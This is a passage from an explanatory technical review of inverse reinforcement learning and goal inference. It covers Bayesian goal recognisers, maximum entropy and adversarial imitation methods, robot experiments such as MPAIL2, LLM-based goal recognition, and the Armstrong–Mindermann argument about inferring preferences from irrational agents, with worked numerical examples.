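|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner | The cost of the cheapest plan | Twice for each goal |
| Ramachandran and Amir | The optimal value of every action | For each reward it considers |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A random partial plan | When a guessed plan runs out |
| Maximum entropy model | Averages over all paths | After each change to the weights |

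A classical planner can also supply action probabilities. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) estimates the cost of the best plan after each possible action and makes the action's probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The observer then judges each move separately, so evidence from the walker's nine blocks would accumulate. The method requires a cost estimate for every action and every goal at every step, and it still ignores how many good plans follow each action.

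Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, go back to a sum. Their robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting a mug on a coaster. A planner proposes several strategies and samples many ways to carry out each one. The learner then scores a strategy by its free energy:

F = −(1/β) ln [ average of exp(−β × cost) ]

where failed attempts count as zero. Suppose one strategy succeeds in only one attempt out of ten, at a cost of 1, and another always succeeds at a cost of 2. With β = 1, their free energies are 3.3 and 2, so the second strategy is better, although the first contains the cheapest single attempt. Zandonati and colleagues argue that people prefer strategies that work reliably. The average also makes the score less sensitive to one lucky sample from the planner.

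### Practising goals in advance

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, keep the maximum entropy model but assume that the reward is for reaching one particular state. Inferring the reward then means inferring that state:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(reward of the path under that goal) / Z(goal)

The partition function Z corrects for how easy each goal is to reach. Suppose someone walks through the hall and up to the attic, and the path earns the same reward whether the goal is the hall or the attic. Many other paths also lead through the hall, so Z is larger for the hall. If Z is three times as large for the hall, the attic is three times as probable as the goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which infers a reward from the states a demonstrator visits, can imitate the wrong policy because it leaves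 out Z.

The method avoids computing Z by letting the agent practise. The agent picks states it has rarely visited and learns to reach them. The learning is contrastive: a network learns to tell states that followed an action from states taken from other paths. A second network learns from the practice paths to predict which goal the agent was pursuing on each. An easily reached state turns up on paths towards many goals, so this network learns not to treat a visit there as strong evidence for any one of them. The second network needs only sampled paths, so the trained policy can replace the planner and remain a black box. The proof that the method infers the right goals assumes that the policy has become optimal.

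In simulated control tasks, the method imitated demonstrators better than earlier methods that also learned without demonstrations. The demonstrators in the main comparison were themselves goal-reaching policies trained by contrastive learning, which suits the method's assumptions. The method also did better at imitating a simulated four-legged robot running, jumping and flipping, but only after Wantlin and colleagues extended the goals to include the robot's velocity. The agent has to practise in a simulator, and some rewards don't correspond to any single goal state.

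### Language models as proposers and recognisers

Zandonati and colleagues use a vision-language model, which reads images and text, to propose what the demonstrator wanted. The model writes each proposal as a short Python program that turns a scene into goals and constraints for the planner. The planner scores the proposals, and the model uses the scores to revise them. The programs can express tasks such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order", so the robot can apply them to objects it hasn't seen.

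A score based only on cost would favour vague proposals. If the demonstrator kept the mug upright all the way to the coaster, both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put it there without tilting it" fit. The learner therefore estimates how often a low-cost plan for the vaguer task would happen to keep the mug upright. If it would do so 5 percent of the time, the more specific proposal becomes 20 times as likely. In new scenes, robots using this scoring had a success rate 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than robots that planned with a vision-language model but had no such scoring.

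Other researchers replace the planner's probabilities with a language model's. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the model estimates how likely an action is for an agent with a given goal and beliefs, and Bayes' rule turns these estimates into probabilities for the possible goals and beliefs. In *AutoToM* (2025), the model also proposes the goals and beliefs to consider. Neither method needs a formal description of the world, but the inference is only as good as the model's estimates of what people would do.

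In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) removed the Bayesian calculation as well. They gave four language models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of goals and some observed actions, and asked for the probability of each goal. They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method computes each goal's landmarks in advance and picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

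| Recogniser | True goal among the top choices, 10% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS appears to beat landmarks when evidence is scarce, but it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for landmarks. When Gusmão and colleagues divided the credit among the goals returned, landmarks scored 39 percent and GPT-OSS 28 percent.

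GPT-4o hardly improved with ten times as much evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general expectations about the tasks and failed to combine the observations. Their prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers had little chance to work through the actions. GPT-4o produced about 900 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, GPT-5.4 about 1,200, and GPT-OSS between 6,800 and 11,200, so some of the gap may reflect how long each model reasoned. But Qwen produced the most tokens of all and often returned an empty answer, so long reasoning wasn't enough by itself.

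## Robot learning when exact planning is impossible

A taxi is on one of a finite number of road segments, so a planner can store a value for each one. A robot arm with seven joints has seven joint positions and seven velocities, all continuous. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 100 trillion states, before adding any camera images. The robot's designers also often have no formula for how objects move when the arm touches them. The planner then can't run the backward pass that computes the partition function Z, so it can't supply the feature averages that the exact gradient needs.

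### Estimating the partition function from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact sum over paths with an estimate from sampled ones. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate out in full. In terms of rewards, it is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(path)) / q(path)

where the sum runs over M sampled paths, R is the total reward of a path, and q is the probability (or density) with which the sampler draws it. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler's preferences. If it draws one path twice as often as another, each copy counts half as much.

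Differentiating the logarithm of this estimate gives an approximate gradient:

∇L ≈ d − Σ ω(path) φ(path)

Here ω(path) is exp(R)/q for that path, divided by the sum of exp(R)/q over all the samples. If the reward is a neural network, the derivatives of R with respect to its parameters replace the features φ. The sampler can still be a black box, but it has to return each path's probability along with the path.

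The two routes to the station, with one turn and three, show how a poor sampler biases the gradient. The drivers averaged 1.4 turns, and at the correct weight of −0.69 per turn the gradient should be zero. If the sampler never draws the three-turn route, the model's estimated average is 1 turn and the gradient is 0.4 at every weight. The learner therefore keeps raising the weight until it is positive, which wrongly implies that drivers prefer routes with more turns.

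Suppose instead that the sampler draws the three-turn route 1 percent of the time, and the learner takes 20 samples per update. About 82 percent of batches contain only one-turn routes and give a gradient of 0.4. A batch with a single three-turn route gives that route more than half of the weight, and the gradient is −0.73. The gradient averages about 0.19 over all batches, when it should be zero. It is biased even though the estimate of Z is correct on average, because it divides one noisy quantity by another.

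Long paths make this worse because q is a product of per-step probabilities. If every action on one path is 10 percent more likely under the sampler than the matching action on another, after 100 steps the first path is about 14,000 times as likely. A few rare samples can then dominate the gradient.

Ghanem and colleagues require q to be above zero everywhere, which their sampler ensures by adding Gaussian noise to the robot's controls. This rules out the first failure but not the second. They also avoid the weights by comparing the average cost of the demonstrations with that of the sampled paths. They prove that this simpler loss is an upper bound on the maximum entropy loss and use it to update the cost after each observed step.

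### A game between a reward and a policy

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed a method (GAIL) that trains a policy directly instead of first finding a reward and then planning with it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns more reward for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a loop that samples paths from the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then improves the policy slightly by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

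If D is the probability that the discriminator gives to "expert", a common choice of reward is

r = ln D − ln(1 − D)

For a perfect discriminator, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between how often the expert visits a situation and how often the policy does. If the expert spends 20 percent of its time near a door and the policy spends 5 percent, then D = 0.8 and the reward there is ln 4, or about 1.39. Once the policy also spends 20 percent of its time there, the reward is zero. So when imitation succeeds completely, the final reward is zero everywhere and no longer represents a goal.

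Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would outlast the game. Their discriminator combines a learned score f with the policy's own action probability π:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

When the policy matches the expert, D is one half, so f equals ln π, the logarithm of the choice probabilities, and doesn't vanish. But this is also the trivial reward that fitted the small bus depot perfectly. Making the reward depend only on the state removes much of this ambiguity. Fu and colleagues report that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones when the environment's dynamics changed after training.

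The policy in these games takes the place of the planner, and it is usually out of date. Suppose the weight on turns has reached its correct value of −0.69, but the policy still splits its trips evenly between the two routes. It averages 2.0 turns, so the gradient is −0.6 and the learner pushes the weight too low. Once the policy adapts to the new weight, it avoids turns too strongly and the error reverses. Running reinforcement learning to completion after every change in the reward would prevent this, but it takes a lot of computation. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that approximating the soft values to within ε takes roughly 1/ε² learning steps, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps, and the learner must repeat this process in every round.

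### Putting a planner back into the game

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy with a planner that works out the next move at every step. The method, MPAIL, learns from recordings of the expert's states but not its actions, so the discriminator judges pairs of successive states.

The planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a standard method in robotics. At each step it works as follows:

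1. It samples many short sequences of actions, mostly by adding noise to its previous plan.
2. It uses a model of the robot to predict where each sequence would lead.
3. It adds up the learned rewards along each predicted path, plus an estimate of the value of everything after the last state.
4. It averages the sequences, weighting each in proportion to exp(return/λ), and can repeat the process from this average.
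5. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

The temperature λ sets how strongly the average favours the best plans. When λ is 2, three plans with returns of 6, 4 and 0 get weights of 71, 26 and 4 percent. If the plans move a gripper 3 cm left, 1 cm left and 2 cm right, the average plan moves it 2.3 cm left. If all the returns were ten times as large, the first plan would get more than 99.99 percent of the weight.

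Unlike guided cost learning, MPPI doesn't divide by the probability of drawing each path, so its answer is biased towards its previous plan. In effect, it replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty on departing from that plan. Han, Bao and colleagues show that the two objectives agree if the starting distribution is uniform. Their proof also assumes that the robot soon settles into the same long-run pattern of states wherever it starts.

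The reward learner only compares the states that the robot visits under the planner's control with those in the demonstration, so it needs no information from inside the planner.

Han, Bao and colleagues tested this on a small remote-controlled car, using a single recorded drive around a track. The recording contained only the car's position and its velocity along the car's own axes. They trained every method in simulation and then ran it on the real car without further training. One comparison method, IRL-MPC, trained a reward with GAIL and then used that reward in the planner. The table covers each method's best five laps.

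| Method | Mean distance from the demonstrated path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward with a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

The expert drove at 1.0 m/s. GAIL's policy kept veering off the path or driving in circles. A planner using the same reward stayed closer to the track, so the reward contained information that the policy did not use. Training with the planner in the loop roughly halved the remaining error.

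Han, Bao and colleagues tested in simulation how MPAIL and GAIL perform far from the demonstrations. The four demonstration drives began within a metre of one point and ended near a goal about 14 metres away, while the test cars started anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square. MPAIL reached the goal from many more starting points than GAIL did, although it could plan at most 3 metres ahead. Its learned values must therefore have guided it towards the goal from places the expert never visited. MPAIL also had an approximate model of how cars steer, which GAIL lacked. A version that learned its own model still beat GAIL, but took longer routes.

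### Training robot arms from scratch

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents MPAIL2, the successor to MPAIL, which trains on real robots without being given a simulator, rewards, recorded actions or pretrained networks. It learns how to summarise camera images, how its actions change the scene, what to reward, and what each situation is worth. A small policy network suggests 5 percent of the planner's starting plans. Before every action, the planner runs five rounds of sampling 512 seven-step plans, keeping the best 64 and averaging them with the softmax weights.

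The robots learned each task from 10 to 15 demonstrations, observed through two low-resolution cameras and the arm's own sensors. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions, had access to the recorded actions.

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Without the planner, best version | Behaviour cloning |
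|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 100 | 62 | 64 | 94 |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82 | 68 | 16 | 12 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 34 |

MPAIL2 learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes, including time spent resetting objects. After about ten minutes it had learned to go back for the block when it missed, while behaviour cloning often carried on with an empty gripper. A reinforcement learning method that was given recorded actions, plus either hand-written rewards or human labels, never succeeded at any of the three tasks within the same amount of practice.

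The "best version" is the one that succeeded most often in tests of versions saved during training. A robot couldn't choose it without a measure of success. The final version did worse than behaviour cloning at pushing and equally well with the mug.

In a simulated pushing task, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues tested the same training checkpoints with and without the planner. After 200 rounds of training, the planner succeeded 70 percent of the time and the policy alone 36 percent. By 500 rounds, the planner's success rate had fallen to 34 percent and the policy's had risen to 63 percent. The reward changed quickly at first, and the planner responded to each change immediately, while the policy had to retrain. Once the reward settled, the policy caught up, and the planner's average moved away from the best plan it had sampled.

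On a real robot, by contrast, the weights were so uneven that the planner effectively carried out the single best plan. The planner still uses the exponential formula, but at that scale of returns it behaves much like the best-path planners of maximum margin planning.

The learned model also limits how far ahead the robot can plan. The error in the predicted reward was 7 percent of the reward's usual spread for one step and 43 percent for seven steps. Letting the reward influence the network that summarises images cut total successes from 244 to 100. In four of five simulated runs, the summaries of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point, so the reward no longer separated demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. MPAIL2 avoids this by training its model of the world only to predict what happens next.

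Whether the learned reward represents the task is less clear. Episodes in which the block ended closer to the goal got higher rewards, as they should. But rewards from untrained networks correlated with the block's final distance from the goal about as strongly, though with a random sign, because almost any function of the camera image varies with the block's position. The strength of the correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that the robot has inferred the goal, although training did reliably make the sign correct.

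Robots that had learned to push a block one way then learned to push it the other way. Those that started from the old networks reached 90 percent in about 20 minutes, while those that started from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88 percent. But by the end of training, the robots that started from scratch were ahead, at 80 percent compared with 64 percent. Both groups learned from new demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the old reward works in a new setting. Carrying over only the parts that summarise and predict the scene helped about as much as carrying over everything, which suggests that the old reward contributed little.

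### Changing the reward and the policy in turn

Some methods drop the game and go back to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, but shorten the planning. In 2022 Siliang Zeng and colleagues introduced a single-loop method that alternates between improving the policy a little and taking one step on the reward. It uses the usual gradient, but computes the expected features from a policy that hasn't finished adapting to the reward.

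Zhang and colleagues studied when this works with neural networks. In one version, the number of value-learning steps grows by one each round, so 1,000 changes to the reward require about half a million steps. Their single-loop version takes one step per change and adjusts the values faster than the reward, so that the policy can keep up with the changing reward. They prove that it gets within ε of the best-fitting reward, which isn't necessarily the true one, in about 1/ε⁸ steps. Halving the error can take 256 times as many steps. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and a finite set of actions, so it doesn't apply to a robot arm with continuous controls.

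Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, tried to guarantee that no change to the reward ever makes the fit worse. Write L for the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and L_old for the same quantity computed as if the policy stayed fixed while the reward changed. They prove that

L(new) ≥ L_old(new) − Cε

where ε is the largest change to any single reward. The right-hand side equals L when nothing changes, so any update that raises it must also improve the fit. The proof assumes that the planner finds the exact optimal policy every time.

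With the published constant C, no update can raise the penalized objective. C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor, so with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9 it is at least 400. L_old is the expert's total reward minus the old policy's, up to a constant, and at this discount factor each total covers the equivalent of ten steps. Changing rewards by at most ε can therefore raise L_old by at most 20ε, while the penalty is at least 400ε, so the guaranteed update leaves the reward unchanged. Chen, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates excessively small.

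The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable penalty. The penalty increases when the reward changes by more than a target amount and decreases when it changes by much less. Between reward updates, PIRO runs several rounds of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. PIRO still limits each reward change, but the formal guarantee no longer applies.

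On five simulated walking and running tasks with one demonstration each, PIRO scored between 93 and 108 percent of the expert's reward. The 2022 single-loop method scored between 87 and 101 percent, and GAIL between 9 and 97 percent. PIRO reached only 24 percent on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Planning still takes most of the computation, and each round of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

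PIRO learns the reward as a separate function, so it can be reused for planning in a different environment. Chen, Zou and colleagues learned a reward for a simulated moon lander in still air, then added wind and trained a new policy on the same reward. In the runs they show, the lander generally coped with the wind but sometimes failed.

### Restarting from the expert's states

Much of the work of planning is exploring places where the expert never goes. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tree of choices in which only the leftmost path, the expert's, earns a high reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has to try every path to find out that the others are bad, and ten left-or-right choices in a row create 1,024 paths.

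Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by restarting the learner from states in the demonstrations. In the tree, the learner could start just before the expert's last choice and compare two actions. It could then start one choice earlier, already knowing how to finish, and work back to the beginning. That takes 20 trials instead of 1,024. Swamy and colleagues replace the planner with these short searches and prove bounds on how well the resulting policy performs compared with the expert. They say the restarts can speed up a family of methods that includes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL.

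Restarting in the middle of a task is easy in a simulator but awkward on a real robot, because someone has to put the robot and every object in position. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to restart by mixing the expert's data into the learner's own experience. The inner search then only has to find a policy that competes with the expert, not the best possible one. Ren and colleagues keep guarantees on the policy's performance and report that their methods need much less practice than standard inverse reinforcement learning.

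In the comparison by Chen, Zou and colleagues, the restart method scored at most about 5 percent of the expert's reward on all five walking and running tasks, while the hybrid method scored between 13 and 71 percent. They used the same number of training steps for every method, so some of the gap may reflect tuning.

Like Abbeel and Ng's, these guarantees apply to the policy and don't ensure that the method recovers the expert's true reward. The shortcut also doesn't carry over when the learned reward is used in a new environment. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't restart from states that an expert visited in the old one, so it would have to search the new kitchen in full.

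### Reading the reward from learned values

*IQ-Learn* (2021) eliminates the separate reward and planner by learning only the soft value Q of each action. The soft Bellman equations then give the policy, as before, and also the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(next state)]

Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1. Their soft maximum, V, is 2.31, and the agent takes the first action 73 percent of the time. If that action leads to a state worth 1 and γ is 0.9, its reward is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The Hotz–Miller inversion for bus engines also starts from values, but gets them from choice frequencies. IQ-Learn trains a network to make the expert's implied rewards high relative to the value of the starting state. Its main theoretical result is that, for a fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions correspond one-to-one, so searching over values is equivalent to searching over rewards.

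The stored values become wrong when the environment changes. If the first action now leads to a state worth 0, its value should be 1.1, but the network still returns 2. Someone could extract the reward and plan again, but any errors in the learned values would carry over into the reward. Zhang and colleagues criticise these implied rewards as inaccurate because training doesn't strictly enforce the Bellman equation. Chen, Zou and colleagues expect them to transfer poorly because they mix the agent's goals with the old environment's dynamics. IQ-Learn scored 31 to 94 percent of the expert's reward in their walking and running tests.

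Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, recover the reward in three stages, each of which runs once. They start with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into expert-like actions through small corrections. The corrections show in which direction an action would become more probable. For an expert who follows the maximum entropy model, they also show how Q changes with the action:

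∇ ln π(a | s) = ∇Q(s, a)

With a temperature of 1 and no prior preference among actions, ln π and Q have the same slope with respect to the action. Suppose the expert's steering angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At an angle of 0.5, the slope of ln π is −20. Integrating this slope from 0.3 to 0.5 shows, without a planner, that Q falls by 2.

The slopes show how actions compare within a state, but not how good the state is, because adding 10 to the value of every action there leaves them unchanged. This leaves one unknown number for each state, the same freedom that Cao and colleagues found. The second stage chooses these numbers by keeping the implied rewards small and setting the value to zero wherever an episode ends for good. The third stage computes the reward as Q − γV and fits a network to the results. The method needs recorded transitions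 from a simple reference policy as well as the demonstrations, but no new interaction during training.

Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the method took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task and was typically two to three times faster than the fastest alternative. Across six tasks, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the 2022 single-loop method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Accuracy fell with fewer demonstrations.

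The theory assumes that the expert follows the maximum entropy model exactly and that the diffusion policy has learned the slopes perfectly. Even then, it guarantees Q only up to the unknown number for each state. The method chooses most of those numbers by preferring small rewards, and a new environment can show that the choice was wrong, as the new supplier did at the bus depot. In their maze and kitchen tests, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered rewards in the original environments, where a wrong choice would do the least harm. Those tests also needed a planner again, because a robot can't act on a reward alone.

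## Inferring goals from people who plan badly

Most of the methods so far assume that the demonstrator chooses well, apart from random mistakes. Suppose the driver believes the ring road takes 15 minutes, when it takes 25 and the side streets take 20. She wants to get home quickly, so she takes the ring road. A learner that assumes she knows the true times has to explain the choice in another way, for instance by inferring that she would give up five minutes to avoid turns. Watching her on more evenings makes the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

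Misspecification is a mismatch between the planner the learner assumes and how the demonstrator really chooses. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the learner treats every mistake as random, it can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If it assumes the wrong bias, such as a preference for short-term rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

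An obvious remedy is to infer the planner from the data too.

### Three explanations of one drive home

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward. They treat a planner p as a function that turns a reward R into a policy π, so an explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which

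p(R) = π

Suppose the driver always takes the ring road, and one explanation is that she minimises a penalty of 1 per mile and 2 per turn. At least two other explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Ring road | Middle route | Side streets | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, reward R | −12 | −14 | −16 | Highest reward |
| Anti-rational planner, reward −R | 12 | 14 | 16 | Lowest reward |
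| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ring road, whatever the reward |

All three explanations predict that she takes the ring road, but they differ on what a self-driving car should do to give her what she wants. Under the first, the car should take the ring road. Under the second, it should take the side streets, which are her worst route under the first. Under the third, any route is equally good.

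Watching the agent in a second environment can narrow down the reward when the planner is known, as it did at the bus depot, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown. If the ring road closes, the rational planner picks the middle route because −14 is the highest remaining reward, and the anti-rational planner picks it because 14 is the lowest. The two minus signs cancel on every map, so these planners always make the same choice. The indifferent planner can also match her choices, because it can contain a list of what she does on each map.

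The same trick works for any reward and any policy, because there is always a planner that returns that policy and ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and others that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit, people often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has four steps:

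1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, and takes very little code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The indifferent planner with a zero reward is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. It is therefore close to the simplest possible pair.
3. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.
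4. A realistic account of a person is more complicated than the policy. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what she will pay, and why it sways her more for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and the evidence offered for it is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Even if the conjecture is false, the realistic account can at best roughly tie with the indifferent planner.

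Two explanations could have programs of roughly equal length and still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and nothing in the driver's behaviour shows which language to use.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that a person's actions usually help her get what she wants, which would rule out the anti-rational driver. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak normative assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from data.

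Another reply is to use other evidence, such as the driver's own statement that she thought the ring road was faster. This helps, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are often blind to their own biases. A learner would therefore need to model how people answer questions as well as how they act.

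### Two ways to learn a planner

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and each adds one more assumption.

The first algorithm assumes the learner knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's actions from those known rewards. It then freezes the network and, in each remaining task, searches for the reward that makes the network reproduce the demonstrator's actions. The known rewards rule out the strange explanations of the drive home. The driver isn't anti-rational if she is known to want a short trip and takes one, and she isn't indifferent if her route changes when her known goal does.

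The second algorithm does not need known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses this network to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The final planner is not constrained to be near-optimal, but it probably will be because this adjustment starts from a near-optimal planner.

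The demonstrators were computer programs moving through 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Their moves sometimes slipped sideways. Besides an optimal agent, there were five biased ones:

- **The naive procrastinator** discounts hyperbolically, which means that its preferences change as a reward gets close. A person like this prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The agent sets off for a large reward, passes a small one and stops there.
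- **The sophisticated procrastinator** has the same preferences but foresees the temptation. It takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing the small reward.
- **The overconfident agent** underestimates the chance of slipping, so it walks close to penalties.
- **The underconfident agent** overestimates that chance and makes long detours.
- **The short-sighted agent** plans only a few steps ahead and goes to whatever reward is near.

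Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose actions with softmax probabilities. The researchers gave the learner 8,000 demonstrated policies. For the first algorithm, 7,000 of these came with their rewards.

### Why the planner can't stay closed

The maximum entropy learner can treat its planner as a black box because it doesn't need to compute how the plan changes with the reward. This works only if the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy, which a biased agent generally doesn't do. To learn from a biased agent, the learner therefore generally has to compute how each action probability changes with the reward on each square.

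With a closed planner, the learner could find out how to change the rewards by altering one at a time and planning again. A 14-by-14 grid has 196 squares, so each update would take 196 extra calls to the planner per grid, or 196,000 for the 1,000 grids with unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues instead use a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of an ordinary planner. They can then use backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a neural network, to work out how to change all the rewards at once.

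Learning the planner also requires access to its internals, because the learner has to adjust the network's parameters. A fixed model of a bias can be treated as a black box if there are few enough candidate rewards to test one by one, since the learner then needs only the model's action probabilities for each reward.

### What learning the planner gained

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring the percentage of the maximum possible true reward that the plan earned. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or noisily optimal agent and used it to infer rewards. They also inferred rewards with an exact planner, assuming a near-optimal agent. The table gives the average percentages for the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

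| How the learner models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed noisily optimal | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned together with rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning methods beat the two fixed assumptions on average, but mostly because they worked on demonstrators with and without noise. On demonstrators without noise, they did no better than the network that assumed optimality. The clearest evidence that a learner had corrected for a bias comes from the two noisy procrastinators, where the first algorithm scored 98.5 and 98.8 percent, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 percent for the assumption of noisy optimality.

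Replacing an exact planner with a network lowered the scores. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1 percent and the two learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5 percent. The exact planner also beat both learned planners on all five biased demonstrators without noise, although its model of them was wrong. The test penalizes such errors only lightly because, as Shah and colleagues suggest, a learner that works out which square is best can earn almost all the reward by going there and staying, even if it misunderstands the demonstrator's route.

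Without the near-optimal start, the second algorithm's average score fell from 86.4 percent to 2.6 percent. Yet this version was the best at predicting actions. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, whose rewards were nearly perfect, predicted only 25.7 percent. All these figures are lower because several moves are often equally good. A planner and a reward can evidently predict behaviour well together even when the reward is useless on its own, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

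### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out mathematically which errors in the assumed planner a learner can tolerate, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard is that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
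|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Softmax over optimal values | Any, if the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong rationality coefficient |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong rationality coefficient, and others with no simple description | Wrong rationality coefficient |

A wrong rationality coefficient is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Doubling the coefficient has the same effect on choices as doubling every penalty.

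The second row is the action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir used. It tolerates more than the maximum entropy model does, as the map with three equally good routes shows. Suppose a driver ignores the number of routes and splits her trips evenly between the shared road and route 3. The action-based model correctly infers that the routes are equally good. The maximum entropy model predicts that the shared road would get two thirds of the trips if the routes were equally good, so it infers that route 3 is better by ln 2, or about 0.69.

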